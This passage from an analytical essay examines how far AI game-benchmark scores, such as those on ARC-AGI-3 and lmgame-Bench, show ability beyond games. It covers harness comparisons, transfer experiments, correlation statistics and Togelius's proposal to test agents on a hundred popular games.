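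*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) tested adding parts instead of removing them, and the result was less clear. All four versions could run Python. The first only had to keep a written description of the game, and the second also had to keep a program of its own design. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth added a fixed program layout and tools for exact replay. Each version played the 25 public games once at each setting.

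| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The fullest version scored highest at every setting, but sometimes by less than a point, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the text-only version. Requiring a program without the other parts made GPT-5.5 perform worse. Small gaps mean little because a single bad run can move the average. On the game *r11l*, for example, the fullest version scored 4.76% in one run and between 47% and 100% in the other three.

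A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort further weakens the case for the program. The text-only agent finished all 183 levels with a score of 95.97%, using 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The fullest version scored 98.77% but used more than three times as many tokens. The same model at the same effort had scored 62.3% when Schema's developers tested it in Codex, the coding tool that Rodionov's agents also use.

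Most of the gap between 62.3% and 95.97% must therefore come from something other than a permanent program. Rodionov's agents had to keep a description of the game up to date, and a controller prompted them to continue after each level and to rethink after repeated failures. Either the description or the controller could matter a great deal, but nobody has tested them separately. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them, although that applies to both scores.

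The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Replacing Schema's program with prose probably also disables its replay and search tools, which need a program to run, whereas Rodionov's text-only agent could still write a short script whenever it needed one.

In Rodionov's main study, the language model mattered more than the design. The average score across the four designs rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the best and worst designs at any one setting were 5 to 14 points apart. If designs are compared using different language models, the results will mostly reflect differences between the models.

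## What a game score says about ability outside the game

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can solve that set of puzzle games. People often also take such a score to mean that the agent would do well at other games, or that it has an ability that would be useful outside games. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent is good at this game | Repeated runs under stated conditions, with a margin of error |
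| The agent is good at games | Scores on a varied sample of games that neither the agent nor its developers had prepared for |
| The agent has an ability that is useful elsewhere | Results on tasks outside games, and a reason to think that the same ability produced both |

Good results both in a game and outside it don't show that learning the game improves other abilities. An agent may be good at *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and at planning deliveries because it practised both. The best evidence comes from training an agent on the game alone and measuring whether its delivery plans improve. Comparing many agents on both tasks is easier but gives weaker evidence.

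A claim about a learning method may not hold for the agents it produces. DQN learned 49 Atari games "without any game-specific engineering", according to Google DeepMind's (2026) retrospective on its games research. But Mnih's group trained a new network for each game, so although the method was good at Atari games in general, the network that played *Breakout* couldn't have played *Pong*.

A game score may not even measure ability at the game itself. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 language models on six well-known games, including the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*. In *Ace Attorney*, the models whose answers most resembled transcripts that fans had posted online tended to score highest. When the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason before answering, that link disappeared, and the ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning. The original scores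 had partly measured how much of the script a model remembered.

### Games as miniatures of real activities

Ying and colleagues, who built AI GameStore, argue that performance across games can show general intelligence. Many species learn through play, and studies associate game playing in people with better spatial reasoning, attention and self-control. Games also condense real activities, as strategy games do with conflict and role-playing games with social life. They conclude that all the games people have made or could make together cover the skills needed to live in the human world, so a machine that could learn any of them as well as a person with the same practice would have those skills.

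Ying and colleagues weight each game by how likely people are to invent it and pass it on. Legg and Hutter's formula instead favours simple environments. Ying and colleagues object that with such a weighting, most of the test would consist of games that nobody would build or enjoy.

The evidence about play concerns people and animals, but a machine may win a game without the skill that people need for it. Noam Brown, then a research scientist at Meta, gave VentureBeat the example of *Counter-Strike*, a team shooting game. He said bots have beaten people at it since the 1990s, largely through fast reflexes and accurate aim, even though the game seems to require cooperation, long-term planning and guesses about hidden opponents.

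Testing an agent on a very wide range of games is a good answer to the objection that a high score may only reflect tricks specific to one game. Fast reflexes win a shooting game but are no help in a courtroom drama, so an agent that relies on a different trick for each game would eventually fail. AI GameStore's 100 games are all casual ones, which is too narrow a range for this argument to work.

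Ying and colleagues' definition of a game includes only those that at least some people can learn and enjoy. Checking a thousand invoices, or waiting three weeks to find out whether a treatment worked, would make a poor game, so designers shorten such stretches or drop them. A machine could do well at every popular game and still be unreliable at slow, dull work where mistakes are discovered much later.

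### ARC puzzles and the arrival of reasoning models

The ARC Prize Foundation argues from history instead, saying that progress on its older puzzles revealed a change that mattered far beyond puzzles. Those puzzles don't react to the player, so they are games only in a loose sense. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger training effort, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

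Reasoning models then spread quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in that year's ICPC programming contest. Coding agents became widely used products in the same period. The ARC Prize Foundation says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify the change precisely.

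"Only" is too strong, because OpenAI had already reported large gains on mathematics and programming contests when it introduced o1 in September 2024. Still, the jump on the puzzles came before most of the practical uses, so the foundation can fairly count it as a success. One success can't show how often a jump on such a test would be a false alarm, and two small systems from 2025 look like false alarms. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and no language training, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters, scored 20%. Both did far better than GPT-4o, even though they can only fill in grids and GPT-4o can draft a contract or repair a program.

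o3's score pointed to a wider ability mainly because o3 was a general model that could do many other things. But o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles, which makes it harder to know how much of the jump in its score came from better reasoning.

### Skill that money can buy

Chollet argued against inferring intelligence from skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. A high level of skill shows little by itself, because developers can produce it by building knowledge into the program or giving it enormous amounts of practice.

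Two agents illustrate the two ways. Deep Blue drew on hundreds of thousands of master-level chess games and examined 200 million positions a second. OpenAI's *Dota 2* agent played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day for weeks. Both beat world champions, but neither could play anything else. In an interview that VentureBeat quotes, Chollet said that a deep learning system can reach superhuman level at any game if it gets "a sufficiently dense sample of training situations" and its network is large enough.

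There is good evidence that large amounts of training can produce high scores in games that researchers can simulate with little compute. Skill is much harder to gain this way in a game with no fast simulator and few recordings of expert play, so a high score there is better evidence of ability outside the game. This is one reason to give an Atari score and a score on a newly released game different weight.

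Chollet's remedy is to measure how efficiently a system learns, but ARC-AGI-3 does this only in part. It counts the moves an agent makes in a new game but not its earlier practice. By Chollet's definition, a model's training is experience and should count. An agent that has practiced on many similar puzzles could therefore look like a more efficient learner than it is.

Richard Socher, the founder of You.com and a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that after AI mastered chess, it had not become smarter than people and "just got good at chess". He compares the excitement to being impressed that a computer can multiply very large numbers, which people overrate because they find multiplication hard.

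This is right about the programs themselves. VentureBeat reports that an agent that plays *StarCraft II* at expert level can't play a similar strategy game at all, and that small changes to the original game make it play worse. But Socher also said that such systems hadn't created value outside the game, and the methods used to build the agents have done better at that than the agents themselves. Researchers used Go-Explore, which Uber had designed for Atari games, to improve the training of a real robot arm. A Finnish team claims to have transferred skills that an agent learned in the shooting game *Doom* to a physical robot. Google DeepMind says that each of its game milestones led to more capable and general systems. But the company is defending its own research, and a list of successes can't show how much of the progress would have happened without games.

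The chess comparison also fits some agents better than others. Deep Blue's developers built it for chess, so its chess results could show little about its ability at anything else. A language model learns from text, code and much else, so if it plays a game well without special preparation, the score measures one of the abilities that this broad training produced. Socher's objection applies again if the developer trains the model on the game or on thousands of similar games.

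### Training on one game and testing on other tasks

The direct test is to train an agent on a game and check whether it improves at other tasks. For *lmgame-Bench*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. One trained on *Sokoban* with a 6 × 6 board, and the other on a simplified *Tetris* with a 4 × 4 board and two kinds of block. The researchers then tested both versions on other tasks without further training. The table shows some of the results.

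| Task | Original model | Trained on *Sokoban* | Trained on *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban*, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| *Sokoban*, 8 × 8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| *Tetris*, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, in two dimensions | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
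| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Practice at either *Sokoban* or *Tetris* improved scores on the other, and *Sokoban* practice nearly doubled the *Tetris* score. Practice also improved performance on shopping and some planning tasks. Performance didn't change on school mathematics and got worse on database queries.

The researchers conclude that the models learned spatial reasoning and planning that carry over to tasks outside the game, but the Blocksworld results suggest that the model may have become better at reading positions on a grid rather than at planning. Solving a Blocksworld puzzle means finding a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and the planning is presumably much the same whether the prompt describes the blocks in words or lays them out in two dimensions. Yet training on *Sokoban* more than tripled the score on the two-dimensional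 version and did not improve the score when the blocks were described in words.

Shopping has no grid, so the gain there needs another explanation. The original model succeeded only 7% of the time, and both WebShop and the games require a series of valid actions over several turns. Training in that response format could account for part of the gain, especially since the tests used the same prompt format as the training. A comparison model trained on the same format, with a task that requires no planning, would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

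A different experiment did find gains in mathematics. *Play to Generalize*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, trained a model of the same size that also reads images, using simple arcade-style games such as *Snake*. The model's scores rose on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about pictures, and on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, although the training included no equations, diagrams or worked solutions. It also beat models that other researchers had trained specifically on visual reasoning problems.

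The two findings on mathematics are compatible. GSM8K consists of word problems, and the original Qwen model already solved 89.5% of them, so it had little room to improve. MathVista depends on reading figures, and practice at a visual game could plausibly help with that. The experiments support transfer between tasks that share a format or a kind of perception, but they are weak evidence that games teach a general reasoning skill. Both used models far smaller than those at the top of the 2026 rankings.

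### Comparing game scores with other test scores

Researchers can also check whether models that score well on games score well on other tests. *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models on its games and on 20 established benchmarks. Model rankings on *Sokoban* were similar to those on mathematics and coding tests, rankings on *Tetris* and *2048* to those on pattern puzzles, and rankings on *Ace Attorney* to those on a language test. The published version, *Lmgame-Bench* (Hu et al., 2026), presents these links as a way to interpret game scores.

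Eight models are too few to show which games are related to which benchmarks. The researchers left out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores vary so much, which leaves five games to compare with 20 benchmarks, or 100 pairs. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if game scores were unrelated to benchmark scores, around five of the 100 pairs would reach that level by chance.

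The researchers also predicted the ranking on each game from the models' scores in five areas: language, physics, visual understanding, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for *Sokoban* and 0.86 for *Candy Crush*, but only 0.25 for *2048*. The high values look less impressive beside the size of the data. In an ordinary regression with n data points and p predictors, predictors made of random numbers explain on average

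p / (n − 1) = 5/7, or about 71%

of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The weights here are all zero or positive, which probably restricts how closely chance can fit the data. Even so, a value of 0.86 from eight models isn't much evidence of anything.

Testing more models would solve the problem of chance, but almost any two tests will correlate across a wide range of models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. To show that a game adds information, researchers would have to find that its score improves predictions of, for example, success at office work, beyond what a general test already predicts.

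### Solving a conjecture and failing at puzzle games

A model can score low on games and still solve hard problems outside them. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s, but it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the public games in the harnesses that OpenAI and Rodionov used. Its 7.8% score was therefore a poor guide to its ability on games of this kind, and a poorer one to its ability in mathematics. A low score is good evidence that an ability is missing only after somebody has tried other reasonable ways of running the test.

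*Playing With AI* (2026), a study of language models at the 1977 text adventure *Zork*, cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning against the "first-step fallacy", mistaking success in one domain for progress towards general intelligence. Yet it takes the models' failure at *Zork* as grounds for doubting their whole path to human-level intelligence. Generalising from one failure carries the same risk, and the study itself calls for tests on comparable games to find out whether the weakness is specific to text adventures.

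The ARC Prize Foundation explains the uneven results by saying that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, while a new game with unstated rules meets neither at the start. The foundation says that people's ability to reason, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a domain. This overstates the difference, since the people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment also did far worse once a game stopped looking familiar.

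### Togelius's hundred games

Julian Togelius has long argued for games as a test of general ability. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), Togelius pointed to a competition in which agents play games their designers haven't seen. In early 2026 Togelius and colleagues proposed a much harder version, in which an agent plays the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store with only as much practice as a person needs. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes this as perhaps tens of hours, with no earlier exposure to the game and no massive simulation.

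Togelius and colleagues think that none of the existing kinds of agent is close. Agents trained by reinforcement learning master one game and can fail when colours or positions shift. Planners are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. The researchers write that language models face "almost certain failure" on a game they haven't seen. After updating a benchmark that had run for seven years, Togelius told NYU Tandon that the language models all "absolutely suck". The researchers also write that the models' successes on famous games often depend on software written for that game.

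According to Popular Science, the paper also cites a curiosity-driven learning agent that may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours, to finish a game, while a person usually works out a new game in under ten hours. That fourfold gap is small compared with the gap for agents that get centuries of practice.

The results of autumn 2026 have made part of this case out of date. Astra earned its near-perfect score on unpublished games, without software written for any of them, so "almost certain failure" no longer describes the best models on unfamiliar games of this type. NYU Tandon's summary also says that language models lack mechanisms for building up knowledge over a long interaction, but ARC Prize found Astra doing this in its notes. In one game it devised a shorthand for the lengths of moving parts and the order in which to change them. ARC Prize had also expected models to keep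 needing more moves than people even in games they solved, and it reports that this forecast was wrong.

Astra also used skills from outside games. When ARC Prize let it run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, it wrote tools for each game. For *tu93*, a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added the rules of combat and a model of the patrols. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, which AI has mastered through heavy training. If so, Astra's skill at that game helped it play others.

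The autumn results don't show that an agent could pass Togelius's test. ARC-AGI-3 games are short and turn-based, while many popular games on Steam run in real time, involve other players and last tens of hours. ARC Prize says its games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not call Astra a general intelligence. More direct evidence is old or limited. AI GameStore's published results cover only models from 2025. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, unveiled in 2025, can play some three-dimensional games that it wasn't trained on, but Togelius and colleagues say such models still need a lot of improvement.

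Training data contamination is a practical problem for the proposal, since the 100 most popular games are also among the most written about. Newly released games partly solve this. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, but this was a single win in the sequel to a game the model had already beaten. A fair trial would use new games as they enter the charts, run each one many times, and compare the model with human players who have similar knowledge of the genre.
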